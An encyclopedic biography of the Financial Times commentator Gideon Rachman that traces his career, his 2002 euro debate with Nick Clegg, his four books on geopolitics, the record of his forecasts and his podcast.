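# Gideon Rachman: his career, his books and his commentary on artificial intelligence

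## From Cambridge to The Economist, 1984 to 2006

Gideon Rachman (born 1963) is a British journalist who writes about international politics for the Financial Times, a business newspaper. He has been its chief foreign affairs commentator since July 2006 and is also an associate editor. According to the World Bank's speaker biography, *Gideon Rachman*, he writes a weekly opinion column and feature articles, most often about American foreign policy, the European Union and Asian politics. In 2016 he won the Orwell Prize, a leading British award for political writing, and the European Press Prize's commentator award.

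Rachman is modest about what the column is good for. In *Easternization* (2017), a Carnegie Council talk on his second book, he called it "a slightly odd job" because he is not an expert on any one place. Constant travel gives him a sense of how people in different capitals interpret the same event. For instance, he was in Washington the week in 2013 when President Obama did not enforce his "red line" over Syria, and he thought it only a bit of an embarrassment. Over the next couple of years, he kept meeting people around the world who took it as a sign that American resolve was failing, a reaction that a specialist on Syria or Congress might well have missed.

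### Cambridge, the BBC and Washington

Rachman read history at Gonville and Caius College, Cambridge, and graduated with a first-class degree in 1984. According to *Luck helps Gideon to summit of journalism*, Zatman's 2012 profile for the Jewish Telegraph, his first reporting came through an uncle who was news editor of the Jerusalem Post when Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982. His career proper began at the BBC World Service in 1984.

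The French think tank GEG (Groupe d'études géopolitiques) and the Carnegie Council, in its biography *Gideon Rachman*, both say that Rachman reported from Washington for The Sunday Correspondent from 1988 to 1990. But the paper, a British broadsheet, first appeared on 17 September 1989 and closed on 25 November 1990. The 1988 date is doubtful because newspapers seldom hire a foreign reporter a year before they launch.

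1988 is most likely the year he moved to the United States. He held a visiting fellowship at Princeton University's Woodrow Wilson School in 1988–89, and the Washington job probably followed it. Zatman gives the same order: the BBC, Princeton, then Washington. He describes Rachman as a Fulbright scholar at Princeton, which need not conflict with the fellowship, because Fulbright grants pay for such stays. He also says Rachman freelanced for the Correspondent, while the institutional biographies call him a reporter. Zatman's profile contains at least one error, as it names Christopher Hitchens as the Correspondent's editor, when Peter Cole and then John Bryant edited the paper.

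Rachman puts much of his career down to luck. For example, a job came up on the American side of The Economist just as the Correspondent closed. He stayed with The Economist for 15 years.

### The Economist

The Economist is a London weekly, founded in 1843, that covers politics and business worldwide from a free-trade, classically liberal standpoint. Rachman held at least six posts there.

| Post | Place | Dates |
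|---|---|---|
| Deputy American editor | Washington | about 1991 to 1992 |
| South-east Asia correspondent | Bangkok | from 1992 |
| Asia editor | Bangkok or London | before 1997 |
| Britain editor | London | 1997 to 2000 |
| EU correspondent and Charlemagne columnist | Brussels | from 2000 |
| Business editor | uncertain | probably between Brussels and 2006 |

Two of these rows rest on judgement. GEG has him editing the Asia pages from Bangkok, though its wording may mean that only his previous job, as a correspondent, was based there. GEG also omits the business editorship, but he almost certainly held that post. *Gideon Rachman*, a biography from the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, says he edited both the business and Asia sections, as does the World Bank. A press report of his move to the Financial Times in 2006 also lists the business post. None of these sources dates it, but his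 other jobs leave little room before 2000, so the best guess is that he held it after his time in Brussels.

Very little of what he wrote in those 15 years carries his name. The Economist prints almost all its articles without bylines, on the principle that what a piece argues matters more than who wrote it. Staff debate the editorials at a weekly meeting open to the whole editorial team, journalists often work on articles together, and editors rewrite some of them heavily. The main exceptions in print are departing editors' farewell editorials and special reports, which are long sets of articles on one subject that name their author once. Charlemagne, the column on European affairs that Rachman wrote from Brussels, is unsigned, though people in the trade knew he wrote it.

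The paper's opinions are also an unreliable guide to Rachman's. In The Independent's *So what's the secret of 'The Economist'?*, a journalist who had spent 36 years at The Economist recalled a foreign editor who fiercely supported the Vietnam war and a Paris correspondent who was a Trotskyist, both writing unsigned articles. An Economist leader on China from 1995 might reflect Rachman's thinking or a view that prevailed over his at the meeting. The occasional pieces he signed elsewhere are better evidence of his own views before 2006, and two of them deal with subjects he has written about ever since.

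### "Containing China"

Rachman had concentrated on Europe and the United States, as a student and as a reporter, until The Economist sent him to Thailand in 1992. Speaking at the Carnegie Council 25 years later, he described the speed of development there as "almost a sort of physical shock". Many of the businessmen he met were Thai-Chinese, and they were beginning to lead a wave of investment into China. South-east Asia had grown by attracting foreign companies to build factories, and he could see the same thing starting in China, which had more than a billion people. He thought growth on that scale would inevitably change international politics at some point.

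He offered this recollection while promoting a book with the same thesis, so hindsight may have made it neater. But he was certainly writing about the strategic side of China's rise within four years of arriving in Bangkok. The Washington Quarterly, an American foreign policy journal, published his 11-page article "Containing China" in its Winter 1996 issue.

Containment, the United States' strategy towards the Soviet Union in the Cold War, meant using alliances and military deterrence to hold a rival within its existing sphere, and waiting. In the mid-1990s some people in Washington were wondering whether to use it again, this time against China. The Independent reported that officials there were starting to think about containment, though in public they disowned the idea and professed "constructive engagement", the policy of drawing China into closer ties with the rest of the world. Tensions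 were already high, because China had test-fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in the summer of 1995, after the Clinton administration let the island's president visit the United States.

The two camps disagreed partly about what trade does to a rising power. Trade might make China less dangerous by giving it a stake in the existing order, or it might mainly give China the money for a larger navy, in which case engagement would help fund the threat. Another objection to containment was that it might create the enemy it was meant to restrain. Leon Hadar, a Washington journalist, made this argument that same January in *The Sweet-and-Sour Sino-American Relationship* (Hadar, 1996), a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He warned that containment could easily provoke a military crisis in East Asia. He credited the Clinton administration with resisting the most reckless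 proposals, but thought its own policy inconsistent and sometimes inept.

Rachman's article discussed the first of the two policies, and the same issue of the journal carried "The Realistic Engagement of China" by Audrey and Patrick Cronin. Two decades later, he warned in his column that inflexibility in either Beijing or Washington could lead to conflict.

### The euro debate with Nick Clegg

The second piece is much fuller evidence, because an opponent made him defend every step. *Is joining the euro still too big a risk for Britain?* (Rachman and Clegg, 2002) is an exchange of letters with Nick Clegg, then a member of the European Parliament and later leader of the Liberal Democrats and deputy prime minister. Each man wrote three letters between 22 November and 2 December 2001. Prospect, a British monthly, published them in January 2002, when euro notes and coins came into use in 12 of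 the EU's 15 countries. Britain had an opt-out, and Tony Blair's government was considering a referendum on giving it up.

Rachman first argued for caution, because nobody had tried anything like the euro before and nobody could know how it would turn out. He said Britain's political system had delivered centuries of stability, probably through luck, so the country had less reason than its neighbours to gamble with it.

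This argument depends on a currency being a political matter, an idea that supporters of entry tended to dismiss as scaremongering, so he set out what a government gives up by joining the euro. It loses the power to set its own interest rates. He pointed out that Scottish voters had turned against the Conservatives partly because high rates that suited a booming south were crushing Scottish industry. He suggested that a single rate could cause even more ill feeling across a continent than it had within a long-established country. A government in the euro also loses some control of its budget, because the EU's stability and growth pact limited deficits to 3 per cent of national income, with possible fines for exceeding the limit. Britain had gone from a surplus in 1988 to a deficit of more than 5.8 per cent by 1993, which under the pact could, in theory, have cost it billions of euros.

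He dismissed the argument that Britain must join the euro to have influence. Countries vote according to their interests, he wrote, so Britain would find allies on opening up markets and lose on labour law whether it used the euro or not. His evidence was the social chapter, the part of the Maastricht treaty on employment rights. Blair had signed it to shape it from within, but Britain and Ireland had ended up in a permanent minority.

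Clegg conceded that the euro was highly political, and he shared some of the doubts about influence. But he thought the independence Rachman wanted to protect was mostly imaginary. He argued that currency traders set the value of the pound whatever the Bank of England wanted. It had risen from 2.18 German marks in May 1995 to 3.43 in May 2000, which badly hurt exporters. In his view, a larger currency would be less vulnerable to the markets, so Britain would gain some control by sharing it. He added that Margaret Thatcher had already given up far more control when she agreed to the single market, and that which group of central bankers set interest rates was "a sideshow" by comparison.

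Rachman replied that he had not used the word sovereignty and was worried about legitimacy, by which he meant whether people would accept decisions that went against them from a body they did not regard as their own. This concern would apply even if Clegg was right about the markets, since "deluded people can still be angry", Rachman wrote. The Irish had already reacted furiously to a mild reprimand from Brussels over their budget. Clegg had also pointed to 5.25 million new jobs in the eurozone since 1999, and Rachman countered with Britain's lower unemployment and faster growth. He did not claim to have disproved Clegg's forecast of British decline, saying there was no hard evidence yet.

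Clegg found this condescending. He said voters could understand that a shared interest rate would not always suit them, and that a referendum would itself confer the legitimacy Rachman thought was missing. Rachman partly agreed that a decisive yes might do so, but he feared a backlash if Blair won it by promising cheaper mortgages. He still held that every economic system has losers and needs a reserve of legitimacy to get through hard times. He doubted that a monetary union could have one while Europeans still thought of themselves in national terms.

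In his last letter, Clegg brought up Ireland, which had shared a monetary union with Britain from 1921 to 1979 without the two countries merging politically. The parallel is weak because, although Ireland had tied its pound to sterling, no joint authority policed its budget, and it could end the arrangement when it chose to, as it did. Clegg ended with a stronger point, suggesting that Rachman really objected to where the EU was heading and that the only way to escape that was to leave. Rachman did not draw that conclusion, then or in the 2016 referendum, when he argued for staying in.

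Clegg eventually agreed that Britain should stay out of the euro. The Independent reported him saying, as deputy prime minister, that joining would have been a "huge, huge error". Rachman's reasoning has held up unevenly. The fines never came, even though France and Germany both broke the 3 per cent limit within two years. His argument about legitimacy held up far better. When the debt crisis arrived at the end of the decade, Greek voters had to accept budget terms that other governments had helped set, and their anger was much as he had described. Even so, no country left the euro, which suggests the union was more durable than he had expected.

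Rachman was in a town on the Dutch-German border when the first euro notes came out of the cash machines. He stayed at The Economist until 2006. By then, according to Zatman, he had grown tired of it. Lionel Barber, the new editor of the Financial Times, had admired the Charlemagne column and offered Rachman a signed column.

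## The Financial Times column and the first two books, 2006 to 2016

Rachman began his signed column in July 2006 and wrote about American, European and Asian politics. The Orwell Foundation lists "Why America and China will clash" and "How Reagan ruined conservatism" among his Orwell Prize entries from around 2010. The foundation's *Journalism prize winner* includes his 2015 columns on Vladimir Putin's "survival strategy" and on David Cameron and Europe.

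The title of one of the earlier entries, "Why 9/15 changed more than 9/11", contains the basic idea of his first book. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Rachman explained the comparison in an interview with Alec Ash from about 2013, *The best books on The World Since 1978*. He said the attacks of 2001 made Americans feel vulnerable but did not make them think their power was limited, and the Bush administration set out to remake other countries in America's image. After the crash, he said, Americans were much more aware of the limits of their power.

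Rachman twice endorsed Barack Obama for president and defended his foreign policy. He thought it sensible to cut military commitments when money was short, and he was sceptical about intervening in Syria. Discussing the reaction to the unenforced "red line" there, he told the Carnegie Council that he regretted the "childish" logic of international affairs, in which a great power apparently had to hit somebody to show it was still in charge.

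### Zero-Sum World

Rachman finished *Zero-Sum World* at the beginning of 2010. It came out in Britain that November, and in the United States, as *Zero-Sum Future*, the following February. Most of it is history, which he needed to explain why the financial crisis would damage relations between countries as well as their economies.

Rachman starts in 1978 because Deng Xiaoping took power in China that year and began opening its economy. Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister a few months later, and Ronald Reagan followed in the United States. Western Europe built its single market, dictatorships in Latin America gave way to elected governments, and the Berlin Wall fell. India began its own reforms in 1991. In 1978 the rich world consisted of Western Europe, North America, Japan and Australia. By 1991 all the major powers belonged to one global economy, though at very different levels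 of wealth. Rachman called these years the Age of Transformation but admitted to Ash that any such dating is arbitrary.

He called the next period, from 1991 to 2008, the Age of Optimism. He restated his argument in *The Rise or Fall of the American Empire* (Drezner, Rachman and Kagan, 2012), a debate in the magazine Foreign Policy with Robert Kagan, a historian at the Brookings Institution who rejected the idea of American decline. Rachman wrote that every major power was benefiting from globalisation, so each had a reason to keep the system going. China's economy was doubling in size about every eight years. The EU more than doubled its membership, and even Russia's leaders took part enthusiastically. At Davos, the yearly gathering of politicians and executives in Switzerland, Chinese communists and American officials said much the same things about trade and foreign investment.

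Rachman argued that the United States, the only superpower, was willing to help a possible rival to grow because American presidents thought they could not lose. They believed that if China embraced capitalism, political freedom would follow, and that if it refused, its economy would fail. The United States could welcome China's growth only for as long as Americans believed this.

The 2008 crisis undermined the belief because it started in the West, and China recovered much faster than the West did. China had grown rich under one-party rule, while the Western model it was expected to adopt was in trouble. Americans began to wonder whether a richer China would mean a relatively poorer and weaker United States. Rachman saw the same reversal inside the EU, whose members had felt stronger together but now feared they were dragging each other down. He called the new period the Age of Anxiety and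 expected governments to treat more issues as zero-sum, with one side's gain being the other's loss.

The term "zero-sum" fits some of Rachman's examples better than others. The United States and China can both get richer, but they cannot both have the largest economy, so a contest over rank is zero-sum. Climate change is not, because everyone loses if governments fail to cooperate. A reviewer of *Zero-Sum Future* in the Yale Review of International Studies complained that Rachman used the phrase as a catch-all for both kinds of problem. This is a fair criticism of the title, but it does little to weaken his forecast that the major powers would get on worse.

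Scott Malcomson's New York Times review praised the book as "perhaps the best one-volume account" of how freedom and prosperity spread after communism. This praise was for the book's history rather than its prediction. The American publisher's page for *Zero-Sum Future* (Rachman, 2011) quotes it without the "perhaps".

Denis MacShane, a Labour MP who had been a Foreign Office minister under Tony Blair, also praised the book in his review for The Independent, *Zero-Sum World, By Gideon Rachman*, but objected to its history. He wrote that Rachman ignored the trade unions of Poland, South Africa, Brazil and South Korea, whose members used strikes and factory occupations to get rid of authoritarian governments. His objection has some force, because Rachman tells the story mainly through leaders and their economic policies, which makes political freedom look more like a by-product of markets than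 it was. The objection matters less for what Rachman expected to happen after 2008, which depended on how governments saw each other.

His recommendations drew less praise. He proposed a research effort against climate change on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The Yale reviewer thought this showed the faith in technology that Rachman had warned against elsewhere in the book. Rachman admitted in the Foreign Policy debate that the book was "stronger on description than prescription".

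### How the forecasts fared

Rachman's central forecast was right. In a 2010 LSE lecture to launch *Zero-Sum World*, he predicted rising tension between the United States and China, and a failure to deal with climate change and the spread of nuclear weapons. Donald Trump imposed tariffs on China in 2018. Joe Biden kept most of them and restricted sales of advanced computer chips there in 2022.

Cooperation on global problems lasted longer than he expected. The United States and China reached an understanding on emissions in 2014, which helped produce the Paris climate agreement a year later. China and Russia also helped negotiate the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. But Trump withdrew from both agreements, global emissions went on rising, and North Korea kept testing nuclear weapons.

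He was too gloomy about the EU. According to International Affairs Review's *Book Review* (2011), he said at a Brookings event in February 2011 that the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, had hinted that the union's survival was not guaranteed. Britain left in 2020, but no other member has followed. The remaining members began borrowing jointly on a large scale that year, and Croatia and Bulgaria have since adopted the euro.

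Rachman predicted the course of the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in December 2010, fairly well. The Yale reviewer credited him with having seen that unrest might break out in Egypt and North Africa. In the 2012 debate he wrote that he still hoped for democracy in the very long run, but that the next decade was more likely to bring failed states, cross-border conflict and mass migration. Syria, Libya and Yemen collapsed into civil war, and more than a million migrants and refugees reached Europe in 2015. Tunisia, the most hopeful case, lost its democracy after the president suspended parliament in 2021.

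The dates he cited for China's economy overtaking America's have proved less accurate. In a Foreign Policy essay at the start of 2011 he cited a Goldman Sachs prediction that this would happen by 2027, and a year later he was using The Economist's date of 2018. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) ranked China first in 2014, but on a measure that adjusts for lower Chinese prices. At market exchange rates, which the 2018 projection used, the American economy was still more than 50% larger than China's in 2025, and China now looks unable to overtake it by 2027 either.

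Commentators already disagreed about how much the size of an economy mattered. In the Brookings extract from the debate, Kagan pointed out that income per head was over $40,000 in the United States and little over $4,000 in China, about the level of Angola. Rachman replied that Luxembourg was richer per head than either country, yet nobody feared it. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, made a better objection in HuffPost's *China and the US*. He argued that two economies of equal size could differ greatly in sophistication, and that exaggerating China's progress might itself cause conflict by making Chinese officials overconfident and American ones afraid. The rivalry Rachman predicted developed without China overtaking the United States at market exchange rates, so his main prediction did not depend on the dates he gave.

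Kagan also pointed out a clear mistake. Rachman had repeatedly predicted that Japan would tilt towards China, and he conceded that he had probably been "overimpressed" by a brief thaw under Yukio Hatoyama, prime minister in 2009 and 2010. He still expected that, over time, trade with China would matter more to countries such as Australia and South Korea than American protection, unless China "grossly overplays its hand". Australia agreed in 2021 to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, and Japan decided in 2022 to raise its defence spending sharply. Because of that qualification, Rachman was not simply wrong, but Kagan's view that a more assertive China would push its neighbours towards Washington proved more accurate.

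### Easternisation

In his second book, *Easternisation*, Rachman extended the argument about China to the whole of Asia and to a much longer stretch of history. He claimed that about 500 years of Western dominance were coming to an end. The book appeared in Britain in 2016 and in the United States in 2017, with a new preface on Trump.

He admitted to the Carnegie Council that this might sound "a little grandiose", but defended it. The period began in the 1490s with the voyages of Columbus and Vasco da Gama. European empires shaped the rest of the world until after the Second World War, when the United States took over, and even its Soviet rival was a European power. Rapid growth spread from Japan in the 1950s to South Korea and South-east Asia, and then to China and India. Those two countries have more than a billion people each, enough to mean they could change the balance of the world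 economy. On the IMF's price-adjusted figures for 2014, three of the four largest economies were Asian.

Rachman had to explain how economic strength turns into political power, and much of his evidence is about what other governments do to keep Chinese business. A Brazilian minister told him that Brazil no longer looked primarily to Washington, because China was its biggest market. An aide to Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, described eight hours of talks with China's premier in which the Palestinians came up for about 20 seconds. The second half of the book is about how governments outside Asia are making such adjustments. The anecdotes come from people with reasons to flatter Beijing or annoy Washington, but they are numerous and come from countries with little else in common.

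He placed the turning point around 2012. Deng had advised China to "hide and bide", which meant avoiding quarrels while it grew. Xi Jinping, who became party leader in November 2012, dropped this advice. Rachman was in a group of foreigners who met Xi a few months later. Xi began by reminding them of China's thousands of years of history, and talked of the "great rejuvenation" of the Chinese people after a century of humiliation by foreign powers.

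In 2012 Rachman thought the United States and China were unlikely ever to go to war, but *Easternization* has a chapter called "The risk of war". One danger was that an ally might draw the United States into a conflict. China and Japan both claim a group of uninhabited islands, and in Tokyo Obama became the first president to say publicly and explicitly that the American security treaty with Japan covered them. Rachman cited this as evidence that Obama was tougher in Asia than his critics admitted. Another danger was the South China Sea, a major trade route where China was building artificial islands to support its claims. In January 2017 Trump's choice for secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, suggested denying China access to the artificial islands. Singapore's foreign minister told Rachman on stage at Davos that this would mean war, and Tillerson later backed off.

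Rachman thought the outcome would depend largely on how the rest of Asia responded, so he warned against treating the contest as a duel between two countries. India had fought a border war with China in 1962 and worried about Chinese-built ports around its coasts, so it was moving towards the United States. Vietnam feared China, while Cambodia was more afraid of Vietnam. He doubted that these countries would ever unite, because China was good at dividing them. The president of the Philippines, Rodrigo Duterte, had just announced a "separation" from Washington. Rachman took this as a striking sign of the way things were going, but warned that it might not last.

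It did not last. Duterte's successor gave American forces access to more bases in 2023. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their disputed border in 2020, and at least 24 died. As Rachman expected, no general alliance against China has formed, though several of its neighbours now work more closely with the United States and with each other. He was also right that China would have trouble at home but continue to rise. A property slump began in 2021, but the country remains the world's largest manufacturer.

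The most substantial criticism came from Jessica Mathews, a former president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. In *Can China Replace the West?*, Mathews (2017) admired the book's range but rejected its thesis. She argued that, besides wealth and military power, the West's influence had always rested on open government, a readiness to build institutions, and help with other countries' security and growth, all of which she found weak or absent in Asia.

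Rachman answered her in an interview with Nicholas Gordon for the Asian Review of Books. He called her review a "characteristic Western reaction" and summarised it as a claim that Western dominance would continue forever. The summary is unfair, because she had written only that Easternisation was not here and not coming soon. His better replies were that China had set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development lender, despite American efforts to block it, and that Trump had pulled out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement meant to put the United States back at the centre of Asia's economy. Rachman expected power to shift through a series of such events, perhaps without any decisive moment.

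Events since then partly support both arguments. The United States has left or weakened several of the institutions that Mathews counted as Western strengths, and in 2025 it dismantled its main foreign aid agency. But China has nothing like the American network of alliances, and Rachman told Gordon that there was no single "East". The book's claim that Western dominance is ending has held up much better than its title, which implies that Asia will take the West's place.

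### Brexit

Rachman told the Carnegie Council that Brexit, though possibly wrong-headed, was also an adaptation to the rise of Asia, since many of its supporters said Britain's future lay with China and India. He noted that Britain had not been very successful at trading with Asia. China was Germany's largest trading partner, and Germany was also in the EU, so membership can hardly have been the obstacle.

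Rachman (2012) wrote in the Financial Times that July that one could increasingly envisage circumstances in which Britain would leave the EU, six months before Cameron promised a referendum. On 21 March 2016, three months before 52 per cent voted to leave, he published "Wake up — Britain is heading for Brexit", one of the first columns by a prominent commentator to predict the result. The American Conservative's *'Brexit' May Be Getting Closer to Becoming Reality* quoted his reasons, almost certainly from that column. He argued that early focus groups suggested undecided voters moved towards leaving when they heard both sides, that polls showed opponents of the EU were more likely to vote, and that the euro and refugee crises had made it harder to win support for Europe.

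Rachman wanted Britain to stay in the EU, which he thought was flawed but important for protecting democracy and security in Europe. This view was consistent with his forecast and with the doubts about legitimacy he had raised in the 2002 euro debate. He told Ash that Thatcher had been "onto something" in believing that democratic legitimacy still belonged to the nation state, because that was what people identified with. If so, an EU that kept asking for more loyalty than voters felt would eventually provoke a revolt, and the way to save it was to ask for less. In "If Europe cannot bend it will break", a 2015 column, he argued that the EU would fail unless it responded flexibly to its members' political demands.

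The referendum was good evidence for his diagnosis in Britain, but weaker evidence for the rest of Europe, where the EU neither loosened much nor broke up. Britain had always been an unusually reluctant member, outside the euro and the passport-free Schengen area, and Rachman may have generalised too much from the country he knew best.

### Prizes

Rachman won the award for best foreign commentator at the 2010 Comment Awards, as The Jewish Chronicle's *Jewish journalists sweep media awards* (2010) reported.

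Rachman won both of his larger prizes in the spring of 2016. In April he won the European Press Prize's commentator award, worth €10,000, ahead of Fintan O'Toole of the Irish Times and George Monbiot of the Guardian. Heikelina Verrijn Stuart, a member of the prize committee, praised his "fair and judicious voice" and said he led readers "around corners" to views that made them think again (Reynolds, 2016, *FT's Gideon Rachman scoops €10,000 European Press Prize for comment*).

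In May he shared the £3,000 Orwell Prize for Journalism with Iona Craig, a freelance reporter who had covered the war in Yemen from the front line. There were 109 entries. According to The Orwell Foundation's *Gideon Rachman and Iona Craig win The Orwell Prize for Journalism 2016* (2016), the judges split the award because the two winners represented distinct schools of journalism. One judge, Frances Cairncross, admired Rachman's "Olympian perception" of the larger currents in the news, and another, John Lloyd, called his views dispassionate and acutely observed. The prize was for work published in 2015, so it did not cover his Brexit prediction.

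## Strongmen, the podcast and the risk of world war, 2017 to 2026

In his first two books, Rachman explained international politics mainly through economic growth and financial crisis. His third, *The Age of the Strongman*, focuses on political leaders. It came out in Britain in April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### The Age of the Strongman

Most chapters cover one or two leaders, roughly in the order they rose. Vladimir Putin comes first, followed by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey, Xi Jinping and Narendra Modi of India. Viktor Orbán of Hungary shares a chapter with Jarosław Kaczyński, who led Poland's ruling party. Boris Johnson, Donald Trump and Rodrigo Duterte come next, then Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, with Benjamin Netanyahu. The last are Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil, Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico and Abiy Ahmed of Ethiopia.

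Rachman says these leaders share four traits: a cult of personality, contempt for the rule of law, a claim to represent the real people against the elites, and politics driven by fear and nationalism. The traits support one another. If voters believe that the nation is in danger and that only one man can save it, they are more likely to forgive him for ignoring a judge. China's parliament scrapped the presidential term limit for Xi in 2018. Duterte urged the police to kill drug suspects, and Orbán spent years warning Hungarians about migrants and the financier George Soros.

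Rachman dates the rise of the strongmen to the last day of 1999, when Putin became acting president of Russia, rather than to Trump's election in 2016, where many Western readers would start. He treats Putin as the model for the rest. He quotes Dmitry Peskov, who said in 2018 that the world wanted decisive leaders and that Putin's Russia had been the starting point, though Peskov, as Putin's spokesman, had an interest in saying so. Alexander Lukashenko had been running Belarus in much the same way since 1994, and Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in 1998, so the date works better as the point when this style of rule reached a major power.

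Rachman's most debatable decision was to group elected politicians with dictators, which he defends by placing them on a continuum. At one end, Xi and Prince Mohammed face no real challenge at home. In the middle, Putin and Erdoğan hold elections but can lock up their opponents. At the other end, Trump, Modi and Netanyahu work within democracies whose rules they treat with contempt. The case for grouping them is that leaders can move along the continuum. Erdoğan came to power through a free election in 2002, and many Western politicians and commentators took him for a liberal reformer. They made the same mistake about Abiy, who won the Nobel peace prize in 2019 and was at war in his own country a year later.

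In *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), the American political scientists Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright argued that elected leaders do the most damage to democracy when they head a party they created or dominate, because its senior members depend on the leader and will not restrain him. Johnson fits Rachman's list badly by this sharper test, because the Conservative party was far older than he was and his ministers forced him out three months after Rachman's book appeared. His government did suspend parliament unlawfully in 2019, and he threw 21 of his own MPs out of the parliamentary party for defying him over Brexit.

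The fates of the others also suggest that the grouping hides an important difference. Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election and later went to prison for plotting a coup. Kaczyński's party lost power in 2023, and López Obrador stepped down at the end of his term. Putin, Xi and Prince Mohammed are still in office. Elections and term limits mattered a great deal to how long a strongman lasted, however similar the men were in style. But Trump won again in 2024 after losing in 2020, so defeat did not end his appeal.

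Rachman ended the book by arguing that strongman rule is unstable because it depends on one ageing man and leaves the succession unsettled. He expected it to fail eventually, but only after causing a good deal of suffering.

### Biden as Trump's heir

In August 2023 Rachman wrote a column headlined "Why Joe Biden is the heir to Trump", arguing that Biden had continued Trump's policies on trade and China. Biden had kept most of the tariffs, and that month he ordered new limits on American investment in advanced Chinese technology. In 2022 he had also signed a law that gave tax credits for electric cars assembled in North America, which angered the EU and South Korea.

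The column deals with Trump's approach to China, which the book's four traits do not cover because they describe how a leader governs. Biden did not govern like a strongman, so if he still kept that approach, this part of Trump's legacy did not depend on having a strongman in the White House. The loss of American confidence that Rachman had described in *Zero-Sum World* explains it better.

"Heir" was too strong a word for the rest of Biden's foreign policy. He worked closely with allies and persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to join his restrictions on chip-making equipment. When Trump returned to office in 2025, he put tariffs on both allies and rivals, at rates far above any Biden had imposed.

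### The Rachman Review

Rachman has presented The Rachman Review, a weekly Financial Times podcast, since about 2019. It succeeded World Weekly, which he also hosted. He normally talks to one guest about one international question for 25 to 35 minutes. *The backlash against AI*, an interview with the author Sebastian Mallaby, follows the usual format of a news clip and a conversation, with links to related articles and a transcript on the newspaper's website. The programme won international podcast of the year at the Political Podcast Awards in 2025, according to his publisher's page for *War is Interested in You*.

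Most of the podcast's guests are academics, think-tank researchers, journalists or former officials. In the autumn of 2026 they included Evan Medeiros, who ran China policy in Obama's White House, and Wolfgang Schmidt, who worked in the German chancellor's office under Olaf Scholz. Dahlia Scheindlin, a columnist for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, discussed an election that had left Netanyahu narrowly ahead but his coalition short of a majority. Serving politicians appear less often, probably because former officials can speak more freely.

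The podcast is weaker evidence of Rachman's opinions than his column, where he has to commit himself. As an interviewer he may raise an objection because he believes it, because listeners will be thinking it, or just to get a better answer. The view in the notes for Schmidt's episode, that it is too early to write Europe off, is Schmidt's, and Rachman may not share it. His choice of subjects shows what he thinks deserves half an hour, but not his position on it.

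In an October 2026 episode called "Are we sleepwalking into a third world war?", the newspaper's foreign editor, Alec Russell, took over as presenter and interviewed Rachman about his new book.

The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney, lists Rachman as a nonresident fellow. In 2022 he was its Rothschild & Co Distinguished International Fellow and gave its Media Lecture. He has also been a fellow of the Norwegian Nobel Institute in Oslo.

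### War Is Interested in You

Rachman's fourth book, *War Is Interested In You* (Rachman, 2026), came out in Britain on 22 October 2026. Yale University Press is due to publish the American edition in February 2027. The title comes from a line that people usually credit to Leon Trotsky, which warns anyone who takes no interest in war that "war is interested in you". Trotsky probably never said it. The philosopher Michael Walzer used the line in 1977 as a paraphrase of a remark about the dialectic, the Marxist idea that history moves through conflict.

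Rachman now devotes a whole book to the risk of war, which had one chapter in *Easternisation*. He starts with the years after the Cold War, when the United States dominated the world economy and international politics. As Western power weakened, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea saw a chance to overturn that order. Trump's return made the situation more volatile.

Rachman summarised the argument in a Financial Times essay on 17 October. According to 愛傳媒's *三戰會爆發嗎？* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the essay, he measured the West's relative decline by the share of world output produced by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. That share fell from about two-thirds in 1989 to 43 per cent in 2022. The decline explains why the challengers have more room to act, but it does little to explain why any of them would choose war, since Brazil and Indonesia also gained ground on the G7 without invading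 other countries.

The four revisionist powers help one another, but unevenly. Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty in 2024. China declared a "no limits" partnership with Russia shortly before the invasion of Ukraine, and Rachman thinks Chinese economic and technological support has been important in helping Russia withstand sanctions. Iran's ties to the others are the weakest. Its 2025 treaty with Russia does not commit either country to fight for the other, and when Israel and the United States bombed Iran that June, Russia and China condemned the attack but stayed out.

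### How regional wars could join

Rachman sets two tests for a world war. The most powerful states must be fighting each other directly, and the fighting must link several continents in a single conflict. He does not think the present wars meet both tests, but he worries that they could gradually come to meet them, citing the Second World War as a precedent.

In *Мир стоит на пороге глобальной эскалации* (Rachman, 2026), a Russian translation of his essay for Der Spiegel, he points out that countries disagree about when the Second World War began. Poland, Britain and Germany date it from September 1939, and China from July 1937, when fighting broke out with Japan near Beijing. Russians date it from the German invasion of June 1941 and Americans from Pearl Harbor that December. Each answer is reasonable, because several regional wars merged into one. People living through the early stages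 could not have known that they were in a world war.

He then goes through the regions, starting with Russia, which has now been fighting in Ukraine for longer than the Soviet Union fought Nazi Germany. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 has killed fewer people than the Iraq or Syrian wars, but it has spread further, to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Chinese military exercises around Taiwan have become more frequent and aggressive, and Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the region, calls them rehearsals for taking the island by force. Rachman also cites the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, which counts 65 armed conflicts in the world, the most since 1945. That total is alarming, but most of those wars have little to do with relations between the major powers.

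The best evidence for his argument is the arrival of North Korean soldiers in Russia's Kursk region in 2024 to fight against Ukraine, which brought an Asian army into a European war. Julianne Smith, then the American ambassador to NATO, told Rachman she felt she was seeing history happen as she watched military experts from South Korea, North Korea's main Asian enemy, brief the alliance in Brussels on the newly arrived units.

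Rachman also cites a scenario that Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary-general, has described in public: if China attacked Taiwan, it might ask Russia to attack Europe at the same time to keep NATO busy. Rachman finds it hard to believe that Rutte would say this unless he had heard in private that people took the possibility seriously. This inference is weak, because Rutte was trying to get European governments to spend much more on defence and so had a reason to talk about the worst case whatever he had heard. Russia would also have to want another war while it was still struggling to win the one in Ukraine.

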